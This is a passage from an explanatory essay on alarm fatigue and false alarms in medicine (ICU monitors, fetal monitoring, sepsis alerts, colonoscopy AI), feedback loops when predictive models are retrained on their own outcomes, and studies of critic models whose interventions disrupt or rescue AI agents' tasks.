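| All from the same 10 people | 1% | 1% | 3,650 |

When errors repeat, fewer people get a false alarm, but staff still have to deal with 3,650 false alarms. In the last row, ten people set off an alarm every day of the year. Staff would soon stop checking on those ten, which is reasonable only as long as none of them becomes ill.

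### Alarms in intensive care

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, counted every bedside monitor alarm in five intensive care units in San Francisco over 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

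Four nurse researchers then checked 12,671 alarms for six heart rhythm problems and found that 88.8% were false. Some had everyday causes. Brushing teeth, for example, can make the signal look like a lethal rhythm. A single patient, whose heartbeat was faint in most of the monitor's recordings, set off 45% of the alarms the researchers checked. One of that patient's electrodes picked up the heartbeat clearly, so software that used every electrode could have avoided many of these alarms.

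Another patient had persistent atrial fibrillation and set off more than 30,000 alarms in six days, or one every 17 seconds. About half were for a high heart rate, because the patient's heart averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute and the hospital's limit was 130. A nurse could have raised the limit to 150, but nobody did.

Better detection would have removed only some of the unhelpful alarms. The monitors raised 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can stop the heart from pumping, and 502 were correct. One patient accounted for 334 of those, and an implanted device ended each episode. Of the other 168 episodes, only 12 lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. Even a monitor with no false alarms would have sounded 156 alarms for the other patients that needed no treatment, alongside the 12 that did.

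Alarm fatigue can lead staff to miss an alarm that matters. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died in 2010 after several low heart rate alarms that nobody working on the unit remembered hearing. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

### Do staff respond more slowly?

One death can't show how often alarm fatigue occurs. To look for it, Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children in a Philadelphia hospital. When a potentially critical alarm sounded while no clinician was in the room, the researchers timed how long the nurse took to come and look. They compared those times with the number of alarms in the previous two hours that had needed no action.

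| Alarms needing no action | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: three-quarters answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: three-quarters answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 minutes | 8.0 minutes | 9.8 minutes | 17.8 minutes |
| 30–79 | 6.3 minutes | 17.8 minutes | 11.6 minutes | 22.4 minutes |
| 80 or more | 16.0 minutes | 28.4 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 57.6 minutes |

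In intensive care, responses slowed at every level. On the ward, the typical response hardly changed, but the slow ones became much slower.

This fits alarm fatigue, but there are other explanations. The study was too small to adjust for how busy the nurse was or how sick the child was. A nurse who is caring for another patient will respond late, and the monitor may keep sounding until someone comes. Slow responses could therefore also cause some of the alarms.

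*Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (2016) found only one other study that compared alarm numbers with response times. On an adult ward, nurses took 57.6 seconds to respond to the patients with the most alarms and 45.4 seconds to respond to those with the fewest. The study found no link between response time and the number of false alarms, so the total number of alarms may matter more than how many are false.

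A slow response isn't always a mistake. Bonafide's team later filmed 100 children in the hospital. PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017) reports that nurses took more than 10 minutes on average to respond and that fewer than 1% of alarms needed action. But they reached the 50 critical alarms in about a minute on average, according to HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017). The nurses seem to have been good at telling which alarms were urgent, and running to all 11,745 would have left them little time for anything else. Alarm fatigue is most dangerous when an urgent alarm sounds like the others. In Bonafide's first study, the text message on the nurse's phone gave only the room number and the word "monitor".

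### Fetal monitoring

Electronic fetal monitoring, which hospitals adopted widely in the 1970s, is a long-running test of constant monitoring. A machine records the baby's heart rate and the mother's contractions throughout labor, so staff can deliver the baby quickly if it seems short of oxygen. The alternative is to listen to the heartbeat at intervals, typically for a minute every 15 minutes early in labor and every 5 minutes in the final stage.

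Cochrane's *Continuous cardiotocography (CTG) as a form of electronic fetal monitoring (EFM)* combined 13 trials involving more than 37,000 women. Twelve of the trials compared continuous monitoring with listening to the baby's heartbeat at intervals.

| Outcome | With continuous monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cesarean sections | 63% more | 29% to 107% more |
| Births using forceps or suction | 15% more | 1% to 33% more |
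| Seizures in newborns | 50% fewer | 20% to 69% fewer |
| Deaths around birth | 14% fewer | 41% fewer to 23% more |
| Cerebral palsy | 75% more | 16% fewer to 263% more |

Seizures are rare, so halving them helps few babies. *How does electronic fetal heart rate monitoring affect labor and delivery outcomes* cites an earlier version of the review, which estimated that monitoring 628 women would prevent one seizure and lead to 11 extra cesareans. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the seizure would have affected the child. Cochrane found no reduction in cerebral palsy, but only two trials measured it, and nobody knows whether preventing these seizures has other long-term benefits.

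The trials also don't rule out a survival benefit. About one baby in 300 died, so even 33,000 births included too few deaths to detect a modest improvement. *A study of an intelligent system to support decision making* cites an analysis that counted only deaths from lack of oxygen during labor, the kind monitoring should prevent, and found 58% lower odds. But the confidence interval ran from 2% to 83%, and doctors have to judge the cause of each death, which leaves more room for error than counting all deaths. Most of the trials date from before 1994, and Cochrane rated most of the evidence, including that on cesareans, as low quality.

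According to *Intermittent Auscultation for Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Surveillance*, a normal heart rate pattern is good evidence that the baby has enough oxygen, but most abnormal patterns are weak evidence that it doesn't. Continuous recording gives staff many more chances to see an abnormal pattern in a healthy baby, which helps explain the extra cesareans.

Many obstetricians thought the problem was that people misread the recordings, and that a computer could do better. The INFANT trial tested this on 47,062 women in the UK and Ireland. All had continuous monitoring, and for half, software also analyzed the recording and showed staff a blue, yellow or red alert depending on how abnormal it looked. Brocklehurst, Field and colleagues (2017), in *Computerised interpretation of fetal heart rate during labour (INFANT)*, hoped the software would both prevent harm to babies and reduce unnecessary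 interventions.

It did neither. In both groups, 0.7% of babies died or had serious problems soon after birth, and their development at age two was similar. The cesarean rate was 24.4% with the software and 23.8% without it.

The number of alerts may be part of the reason. At least one appeared in 97.5% of labors, so staff could learn almost nothing from seeing one. Red alerts appeared in about 11% of labors, but when an expert reviewed the last red alert in 473 recordings, only 58% were valid. In another 27%, the monitor had picked up the mother's heartbeat instead of the baby's.

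The more important reason is probably that the software addressed the wrong step. Expert reviewers judged that better care might have prevented 27 of 71 bad outcomes. In most of these 27 cases, staff had recognized the abnormal heart rate but then managed it badly, which an earlier or clearer alarm can do little to prevent.

*Generational Leaps in Intrapartum Fetal Surveillance* objects that the same staff treated both groups, so they may have learned from the software and become better at reading recordings without it. That could have hidden a benefit, though Brocklehurst and colleagues expected the software to help most where staff were naturally poor at spotting patterns, which exposure to it wouldn't fix. A stronger objection is that INFANT was built to look for the same features as a midwife or doctor. *Challenges of Developing Robust AI for Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring* notes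 that all three systems tested in randomized trials broadly copied human guidelines. The trials therefore don't rule out a benefit from newer AI that finds warning signs people can't see.

### Sepsis alerts

In an outside test that University of Michigan researchers published in 2021, the original version of the Epic Sepsis Model flagged 18% of hospitalizations and still missed 67% of sepsis cases.

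The evidence on sepsis alerts in general is more encouraging. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts. *Digital innovation in healthcare* used the records of 718,000 patients to study three hospital groups in England's National Health Service that introduced sepsis screening tools, one of which was paper-based. It found that deaths fell significantly in two of the three groups, after allowing for existing trends.

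The alerts may have saved fewer lives than this improvement suggests. If alerts lead doctors to diagnose milder cases of sepsis, the death rate among sepsis patients will fall even if the alerts save nobody, much as survival rose when Kyoto began finding harmless tumors in infants. Hospitals also tend to improve other parts of their sepsis care when they introduce alerts.

Randomized trials avoid most of these problems, but the effects can be small. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a Thai trial in which a machine learning alert raised the share of sepsis patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. The median wait fell by only four minutes, from 50 to 46, because staff at that hospital were already fast, which left little to improve.

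### Two colonoscopy systems

The most direct evidence that false alarms can cancel out the benefit of AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths, called polyps, in the bowel. AI systems analyze the video and draw a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The main targets are adenomas, polyps that can turn into cancer.

*A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems* (Chung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested a prototype, System A, and a later commercial version, System B, against ordinary colonoscopy at a screening center in Seoul. On test videos, both systems found every polyp, but System A wrongly marked 3.2% of frames and System B 0.6%.

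| | No AI | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,591 | 763 | 693 |
| False alarms per minute on test videos | | 3.28 | 1.24 |
| Patients with an adenoma found | 44.3% | 43.4% | 50.4% |
| Patients with removals in whom nothing removed was significant | 23.8% | 29.2% | 21.3% |

Systems A and B did equally well on sensitivity in the test videos. But System A found adenomas in no more patients than doctors did without AI, and it seems to have led to more needless removals. With System B, adenomas were found in more patients, and needless removals did not increase.

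Eight doctors used both systems, so differences in skill are unlikely to explain the gap. But Chung and colleagues did not assign patients at random, and the systems differed in more than their false alarms. System B's developers filtered its output, which made it slower to mark a polyp (1.0 seconds instead of 0.5). They also trained it on images of nearly three times as many polyps, so some of its advantage may come from better training.

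*Computer-Aided Detection False Positives in Colonoscopy* (Hsieh, Tang and colleagues, 2021) describes an analysis that found about 27 false alarms per colonoscopy. Doctors dismissed 94% of them immediately, and investigating the rest took only about 1% of the time spent withdrawing the camera. The false alarms therefore probably mattered mainly because they distracted doctors. A doctor who glances at a fold in the bowel wall 27 times may be looking away from a real polyp on one of those occasions.

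Some doctors turn the system off. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists. Those early in their careers liked having "extra eyes", while most of those late in their careers found the alerts distracting and stopped using the AI. Thirteen interviews can't show how common this is, but it could help explain why AI raises adenoma detection in randomized trials, where doctors usually have to leave it on, and often doesn't in everyday practice.

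### How a missed problem can lead to more alarms

Alarm fatigue could make itself worse. If staff who have learned to ignore alarms miss a real problem, the hospital might lower the alarm threshold to catch the next one sooner. This would cause more alarms, so staff would ignore more of them and be more likely to miss another problem.

Researchers have observed parts of this loop. The Philadelphia studies fit the first part, and *Implementing the IMPALA continuous monitoring system for paediatric critical care in Malawi* reports that false alarms led nurses to ignore monitors, change the limits or switch the alarms off. In the 2010 death, ignored alarms led to a miss.

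A lower threshold also plainly brings more alarms. Hsieh and colleagues describe a colonoscopy system that marked anything with at least a 30% probability of being a polyp. Lowering this to 10% raised its sensitivity from 88% to 94%, but the share of frames with a false alarm rose from 2.7% to 7.8%. What counts in practice is the share of polyps that the software marks and the doctor then notices:

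$$\text{share caught} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{share of correct alarms that staff act on}$$

The more sensitive setting produces nearly three times as many false alarms. If those extra alarms made doctors overlook just one in 15 of the polyps they would otherwise have acted on, that setting would catch slightly fewer polyps than the less sensitive one.

The evidence that a miss leads hospitals to lower the threshold is less direct. Blame and fines give them a reason to do so, and the Italian banks mentioned earlier filed more reports after inspections. But the response to alarm fatigue in American hospitals was the opposite. In the years after the 2010 death, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, made alarm safety a national goal and told hospitals to have policies for managing alarms by 2016.

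The response to a miss may therefore depend on how investigators explain it. Finding that staff had stopped listening gives them a reason to cut the number of alarms, but if they see only that the alarm came too late, they have a reason to lower the threshold, which could make the next miss more likely.

### Reducing the number of alarms

The safest way to reduce alarms is to fix the causes of false ones. In a study covered by the systematic review, changing patients' electrodes every day cut alarms by 46% per bed. In a randomized trial, disposable wires cut alarms about faulty connections by 29%. Neither change makes the monitor less sensitive to a real emergency. Hospitals could also make better use of existing settings. Only a third of the pacemaker patients in San Francisco had the monitor's pacemaker mode switched on.

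Waiting before sounding an alarm can greatly reduce false alarms from brief errors. If the monitor in the first example raised an alarm only after two bad days in a row, the share of healthy people flagged in a year would fall from 97% to less than 4%. But every real alarm would come at least a day later. Waiting also doesn't prevent false alarms for the ten people whose readings are wrong every day.

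How long an alarm can safely be delayed depends on how quickly the problem does damage. One of the San Francisco units monitored for signs of poor blood flow to the heart, and 91% of those alarms lasted less than a minute. By the usual definition, these signs count only if they last at least a minute, so a one-minute delay would have removed those alarms without losing any that met the definition. The same delay would be much too long for an alarm that signals the heart has stopped.

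Widening alarm limits is riskier. The systematic review describes a randomized trial in patients recovering from anesthesia. Some monitors sounded when blood oxygen fell below 90%, and others when it fell below 85%. The lower limit cut alarms by 61%, but the share of patients whose oxygen was truly low for more than a minute rose from 2% to 6%. The researchers calculated that keeping the limit at 90% and waiting 15 seconds before sounding the alarm would have removed about as many alarms, though it would have delayed the response to sudden, severe drops.

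Filters have a similar weakness. Hsieh and colleagues describe one that cut a colonoscopy system's false positive rate from 12.5% to 6.3%. Most false alarms in colonoscopy last less than half a second, so a filter could remove them by hiding brief alerts. However, it might also hide the alerts that would help most, because the polyps that doctors miss tend to be on screen for less time than the ones they find.

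Grouping treats repeated alarms from one cause as a single event. Drew and colleagues suggest sounding an atrial fibrillation alarm only when the rhythm starts or stops. For the patient with the persistent rhythm, that would have replaced 15,296 alarms with very few. Grouping works here because repeated alarms for the same ongoing rhythm add no new information. The eight-hour mute for sepsis alerts failed because later alerts often did.

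Developers are now building AI to decide which alarms to silence. *Veritas-RPM* (Misro, Sharma and Gowda, 2026) tested such a system for patients monitored at home, and it suppressed 82 of 98 simulated false alarms. Because the test contained only false alarms, a program that silenced everything would have scored 100%. A useful test would also include real emergencies and count how many the system silences.

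Hospitals have sometimes cut alarms sharply with no obvious harm. In one study in the systematic review, a children's ward changed electrodes daily, adjusted its alarm limits and delays, and stopped monitoring children who no longer needed it. Alarms fell from 180 to 40 per patient per day. Staff reported no missed emergencies, but such emergencies are rare enough that a single ward could easily have avoided missing one by chance.

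Another hospital monitored the blood oxygen of every patient on a ward, but it set wide alarm limits and delayed the alarms so that each patient set off only about four a day. Emergency rescues fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges, and transfers to intensive care fell by almost half. The study had a comparison group but wasn't randomized. It suggests that constant monitoring can help patients when alarms are rare enough for nurses to answer.

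## How past interventions hide their own harm

A hospital that reduces its alarms can count the emergencies that staff then miss, but unnecessary treatments are much harder to count because most patients who didn't need treatment do well after it. Their good results make the alarm look correct. If developers train the next version of the monitor on those results, it may raise more alarms of the same kind.

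### The missing comparison

Suppose doctors treat 1,000 people after an alarm, and 950 of them do well. Each patient fits one row of this table, but the hospital sees only the last column.

| Without treatment | With treatment | Effect of treating | What the hospital sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does well | Does well | No benefit | Good outcome |
| Does badly | Does well | Prevents harm | Good outcome |
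| Does well | Does badly | Causes harm | Bad outcome |
| Does badly | Does badly | No benefit | Bad outcome |

The treatment might have saved all 950 or none of them. The causes of the 50 bad outcomes can be unclear too. A torn artery has an obvious cause, but a patient who dies of an infection caught during an unnecessary hospital stay can look like someone doctors treated too late.

Comparing treated people with similar untreated people would show whether treatment helped on balance, but once staff treat everyone who sets off an alarm, no similar untreated group remains.

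### The popularity paradox

The public health doctors Angela Raffle and Muir Gray pointed out that the more overdiagnosis a screening program causes, the more people believe it saved them, which can make harmful screening popular. They called this the popularity paradox.

In the group of 100,000, early treatment spared about 43 people from serious harm, but doctors also treated 107 whose condition would never have caused symptoms. Most of those 107 also did well, and they had just as much reason to feel grateful. If a more sensitive monitor found 100 more harmless cases, up to 100 more patients would feel grateful, but no more people would be spared serious harm.

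The extra diagnoses also make the disease look more common. That makes people feel more at risk and strengthens the case for more screening, as *Focusing on overdiagnosis as a driver of too much medicine* explains. Some of the health professionals in the studies that Piessens and colleagues reviewed did not count overdiagnosis as a harm, because they thought the purpose of screening was to find more small cancers.

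In a 2024 survey of 603 people in the UK, *Evolving attitudes towards cancer screening*, 93% said that routine cancer screening is almost always a good idea. Only 51% had heard of cancers that grow too slowly to cause problems, and 75% said they would want a test for one.

A program can be popular whether it saved many lives or did harm, so gratitude is a poor way to tell which it did. The UK Biobank study found that people can be glad to know about a finding even when their family doctors think it left them worse off.

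### When a monitor learns from its own alarms

Developers retrain monitors because patients and medical practice change. They collect recent records, label each patient as having had the condition or not, and fit the model to those labels. If a doctor believed a false alarm and entered the diagnosis, the label is wrong, and the new model learns that similar patients have the condition. The misread heart tracings described earlier could have this effect, because some of the misreadings became final diagnoses.

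In a hypothetical example, a hospital sees 10,000 similar patients a year, of whom 500 have the condition and 100 die of it, regardless of the monitor. The developer sets the threshold so that the monitor flags 5% of the patients recorded as healthy. The original monitor flags 475 of the people with the condition and 475 of the 9,500 without it. Doctors treat all 950 and record them as having the condition. They later diagnose the 25 people the monitor missed from their symptoms, which brings the number of recorded cases to 975.

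When the developer retrains the monitor on these records, all 950 alarms look correct. The false alarm rate appears to be zero, so the developer lowers the threshold until 5% of the 9,025 patients recorded as healthy would get an alarm. This adds 451 people with milder signs, and the same thing happens a year later.

| | Original monitor | Retrained once | Retrained twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 500 | 500 | 500 |
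| Correct alarms | 475 | 475 | 475 |
| False alarms | 475 | 926 | 1,355 |
| Recorded cases | 975 | 1,426 | 1,855 |
| Apparent base rate | 9.8% | 14.3% | 18.6% |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 50% | 34% | 26% |
| Deaths per 100 recorded cases | 10.3 | 7.0 | 5.4 |

After two rounds, the condition looks nearly twice as common and half as deadly, although nobody's health has improved. Real records would be less contaminated, because doctors reject some alarms and lab tests contradict others.

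*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) used records of about 31,000 intensive care stays to simulate what happens when a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors switch to comfort care, and the patient dies as a result. The researchers changed these patients' labels from survival to death and retrained the model up to 50 times. Its false alarm rate started at 20% and kept rising.

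The problem didn't show up in the AUC, a standard accuracy measure. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a random patient who has the outcome higher than a random patient who doesn't. It stayed stable because the model still ranked patients in roughly the same order while the threshold moved down the ranking.

The false alarm rate rose more slowly when the simulated doctors sometimes overruled the model. The best remedy Adam and colleagues tried was to retrain the model without any of the new records it had flagged. This worked almost as well as removing all the incorrect labels and no others.

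A risk-averse monitor is especially vulnerable, because a low threshold produces more false alarms for the next version to learn from. In a follow-up paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) found that models with fewer initial false alarms deteriorated more slowly. Correcting a random half of the wrong labels helped more than raising the threshold enough to halve the false alarms. A hospital could do something similar by having specialists recheck a random sample of treated cases.

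### When good treatment makes alarms look false

Effective treatment can distort the records in the opposite direction. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and a steroid, and the patient's blood pressure never falls. The alarm was correct but looks false, so the model can seem less accurate when doctors respond to it effectively.

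The distortion depends partly on what the hospital counts as a case. If it counts diagnoses that doctors make after an alarm, needless treatment makes the alarm look correct. If it counts later events such as cardiac arrests, treatment that prevents the event makes the alarm look false.

Retraining a risk model on the results of successful treatment can undo the success. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) compares this to concluding from low flu rates in a vaccinated population that nobody needs the vaccine. The paper proves that repeated retraining can make a risk score swing back and forth forever. For example, suppose a group's risk is 40% without treatment and 5% with it, and doctors treat anyone whose score is above 10%. The first model gives a score of 40%, so doctors treat the group and its risk drops to 5%. The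 retrained model gives a score of 5%, so doctors stop treating the group and its risk returns to 40%.

Successful treatment can also lead to more false alarms. In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) ran simulations with data from 130,000 patients. One of the models they tested predicted deaths in intensive care. They set its threshold to catch 90% of deaths, then assumed that doctors prevented 5% of the deaths it correctly predicted. After one round of retraining, its specificity (the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged) was 27%, compared with 44% if its predictions had changed nothing. The patients doctors saved had dangerous readings but survived, which probably made survivors harder to distinguish from patients who died.

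Averaged over all rounds of retraining, specificity fell less sharply, from 60% to 48%. The simulation also assumed that neglect harmed 1% of the patients whom the model correctly cleared, so prevented deaths may not explain the whole decline.

### Harmful predictions that look accurate

Researchers call a prediction performative when it changes what it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a driving route that becomes congested because many people hear it is the fastest. Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that accurate predictions are always possible, even when they influence events, but are often undesirable.

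van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when this happens in medicine. To see how, imagine a model that puts 1,000 people in a high-risk group and 1,000 in a low-risk group. Doctors used to treat nobody, and now they treat the high-risk group.

| Treatment | Strokes in high-risk group | Strokes in low-risk group | AUC |
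|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50 | 0.59 |
| Prevents half the strokes | 50 | 50 | 0.50 |
| Causes 50 extra strokes | 150 | 50 | 0.64 |

A hospital that judged the model by its AUC would abandon it when the treatment worked and keep it when the treatment did harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful cases in their numerical experiments where the AUC rose by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects.

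A model is well calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts. For example, if it gives a group of people a 20% risk of stroke, 20% of them have one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has not changed anyone's outcome. Either doctors treated the same people as before, or the change in treatment had no effect.

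These results assume that the model sorts patients into two groups and that doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. Doctors also rarely use treatments that do harm on average, because trials usually rule them out. But a treatment that helps on average can still harm some groups, and a monitor may lead doctors to give it to people with milder disease than those in the trials.

Predictions can also come true because doctors withhold treatment. In a hypothetical case from Balcarcel and colleagues, a model gives patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers a blood-oxygenating machine only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so these patients don't get it and die. After retraining, the model puts similar patients' chance of survival at zero. Doctors would have no way to find out whether all of the patients would have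 died even with the machine. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* also discusses this problem.

### Evidence from systems in use

Most of this evidence comes from simulations and proofs. The simulations used real patient records, but the researchers had to assume how doctors would respond and which outcomes would change. The misread heart tracings came from real patients, but they don't show what happens when developers train a new model on records with such errors.

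The closest thing to a measured feedback loop comes from housing. The 2022 paper by Adam and colleagues cites an analysis which found that price estimates on the real estate website Zillow amplified errors in house prices, particularly by inflating them after an overestimate. No comparable study seems to have followed a hospital monitor through several rounds of retraining. Silent testing, which Tuttle and colleagues used for the sepsis model, can't detect this kind of feedback because nobody acts on the alarms.

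Hospitals could make such studies possible by recording which patients' care a prediction influenced, as Vaid recommends in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*. But Vaid and colleagues found that adding this information to the training data, or leaving those patients out, only partly restored accuracy.

### Recovering the comparison

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests learning from cases in which doctors had no AI prediction or treated the patient despite an unfavorable one. This requires nothing extra, but doctors usually have a reason for ignoring an alarm, such as a patient who looks well. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) warns that patients who received a score but no treatment are not a sufficient comparison group. For a fair comparison, something unrelated to the patient's health, such as chance,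 must influence who gets treatment.

One option is to delay some low-risk interventions at random. Suppose 1,000 people have a borderline alarm. Doctors treat 500 immediately and recheck the other 500 two weeks later, treating anyone who gets worse in the meantime. If 15 people deteriorate in the first group and 20 in the second, the results suggest that immediate treatment prevented about five cases and that about 480 of the 500 would have been fine without it. But a difference of five could easily be chance, and reliably distinguishing 3% from 4% takes about 5,000 people in each group. The delay also has to be short enough that waiting does little harm.

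Hospitals can also withhold the risk score from a random "hold-out" group, while leaving doctors free to treat those patients as they think best. In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) think this could be acceptable for a Scottish model that estimates the one-year risk of emergency hospital admission, because the danger is rarely immediate and the score is only a small part of a family doctor's decision. They reject it for the Epic Sepsis Model, even with consent, because a missed alert could kill someone and patients that ill can't consent freely.

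Using only volunteers would respect patients' choices, but volunteers differ from other patients, so a model trained on them could be less accurate for everyone else. Chislett and colleagues point out a further trade-off, which is that the scores most dangerous to withhold tend to be those for which inaccuracy does the most damage.

In a staggered introduction, hospitals start using the monitor at different times, in random order, and researchers compare those that have it with those still waiting. This avoids treating patients in the same hospital differently. Researchers in Wales used this design to test a model that predicts emergency admissions. The design is easiest to justify when a health system can't install the monitor everywhere at once, but patients at the last hospitals still wait longer for any benefit. Researchers also have to allow for other changes over time. The comparison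 ends once every hospital has the monitor, so it can't supply clean data for later retraining.

Comparing reviewers can help identify unnecessary interventions without withholding intervention from anyone. Suppose a rota assigns alarms to two doctors regardless of how ill the patients are, and each reviews 1,000. One orders 300 biopsies and the other orders 200. If their patients fare equally well over the following years, the extra 100 biopsies probably did no good. This conclusion applies only to borderline patients, about whom the doctors would disagree. The comparison fails if one doctor is also better at treating people or gets the harder cases. Reviewers may also start ordering more biopsies if they think the hospital will use the data to blame them for missed cancers.

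## Interrupting AI agents and robots that would have succeeded

The comparison that hospitals struggle to make is much easier with AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks through actions such as searching the web or editing files. Researchers can run the same task with and without a monitor's interventions, or save a run partway through and try several responses from that point.

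Agents behave somewhat randomly, so two runs of a task can end differently even if nobody intervenes. But researchers can repeat the runs as many times as their budget allows and average the results.

### Recovery and disruption

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) compared agents working alone with the same agents working under a critic, a second model that steps in when it predicts failure. An intervention recovers a task if the agent fails it alone but completes it with the critic, and disrupts a task if the agent completes it alone but fails it with the critic.

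Suppose the agent alone fails a share $p$ of its tasks, and the intervention recovers a share $r$ of those failures and disrupts a share $d$ of the successes. Then

$$\text{change in success rate} = p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

and intervening helps only when

$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}$$

This has the same form as the treatment threshold, with disruption as the harm and recovery as the benefit. The critic's accuracy matters only through its effect on $r$ and $d$.

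Vasudev and colleagues estimated these rates in a pilot of 50 tasks from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The agent ran on Qwen-3-8B, a small open model. The critic's interventions recovered about 12% of the agent's failures and disrupted about 56% of its successes, so the break-even failure rate was 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56), or 82%. The agent failed 89% of the tasks, just enough for intervention to help. The table applies the same recovery and disruption rates to 1,000 tasks at different failure rates.

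| Failure rate without the critic | Tasks recovered | Tasks disrupted | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89% | 107 | 62 | +45 |
| 82.4% | 99 | 99 | 0 |
| 40% | 48 | 336 | −288 |

The 56% is a rough estimate, because each pass through the 50 tasks contained only about five successes to disrupt. Some of those disruptions were probably due to chance. An agent that completes a chore one time in ten will usually fail on the next run with or without an intervention, and that failure counts as a disruption. Chance also produces recoveries, so the net change is more reliable than either the disruption rate or the recovery rate.

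The critic improved results in the full test, as it had in the pilot, but by less than the pilot implied. On all 202 tasks, the agent completed 5.8% alone and between 6.9% and 8.6% with the critic, depending on the version. Given how often the agent failed alone, the pilot's numbers imply a gain of about 8 percentage points, but the best version gained 2.8.

### An accurate critic that did harm

The critic's AUROC (the AUC described earlier) was 0.94, so it was very good at ranking steps from failed runs as riskier than steps from successful ones. When it estimated a chance of failure above 60%, it either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or added a warning that the action might lead to failure. Vasudev and colleagues tested four versions, running each intervention with and without a correction for overconfident scores.

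The experiments tested three agents on three benchmarks, including HotPotQA, which asks questions that require combining several facts, and GAIA, which sets research tasks that often require web searches and other tools.

| Benchmark | Agent | Success rate alone | Success rate with the critic, worst to best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
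| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

Even the best version of the critic lowered MiniMax-M2.1's score on HotPotQA by about 26 points. The critic was somewhat less accurate for this agent, but its AUROC was still 0.90. A high failure rate didn't guarantee a benefit either. Qwen-3-8B failed 81% of the GAIA tasks, and every version of the critic made it perform worse. However, GAIA had only 30 tasks, so a drop of a few points could be chance.

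On HotPotQA, all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, on questions the agent would otherwise have answered correctly almost at once. One question asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The agent alone immediately gave the right answer, Laurie Metcalf. When the critic was added, an early intervention led the agent to search, the search triggered another intervention, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. Such cascades, which also occur in medicine, were common. The share of HotPotQA questions that MiniMax-M2.1 left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1% with the critic.

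Some interventions did help. One question asked whether Nick Carter or Brady Seals had released more solo albums. The agent guessed Carter without the critic, but when the critic intervened, it looked the question up and correctly answered Seals.

Changing the alarm threshold didn't solve the problem. Vasudev and colleagues tried six thresholds with Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, and the best gave a 54% success rate, below the 57% the agent achieved alone. The original threshold gave 51%, barely better than the 49% from intervening equally often at random. Barring interventions before the sixth step raised the rate to 53%. But the same kind of delay eliminated the gains on ALFWorld, where early interventions were useful.

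Vasudev and colleagues estimated that even a critic that predicted failure perfectly, and so intervened only in runs that were going to fail, would add only 4 to 8 points on HotPotQA. Letting the agent finish the task twice and always choosing the better result would add 7 to 11 points, because it never interrupts a run. However, that would take more computing time, and a real system wouldn't always choose correctly.

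### Predicting the value of stepping in

Two runs can be equally likely to fail but need different responses. In one, a stronger agent could take over and finish the task. In the other, the agent has made a mistake that nobody can undo, so the best choice is to give up. A monitor that predicts only the chance of failure gives both runs the same score.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, replayed ALFWorld runs to a chosen point, then tried each available action from there: letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert program, or quitting. A success scored 1, a failure −1 and quitting 0, with small deductions for each handoff and each extra step. They measured a monitor's regret as the gap between the score of the action it chose and that of the best available action.

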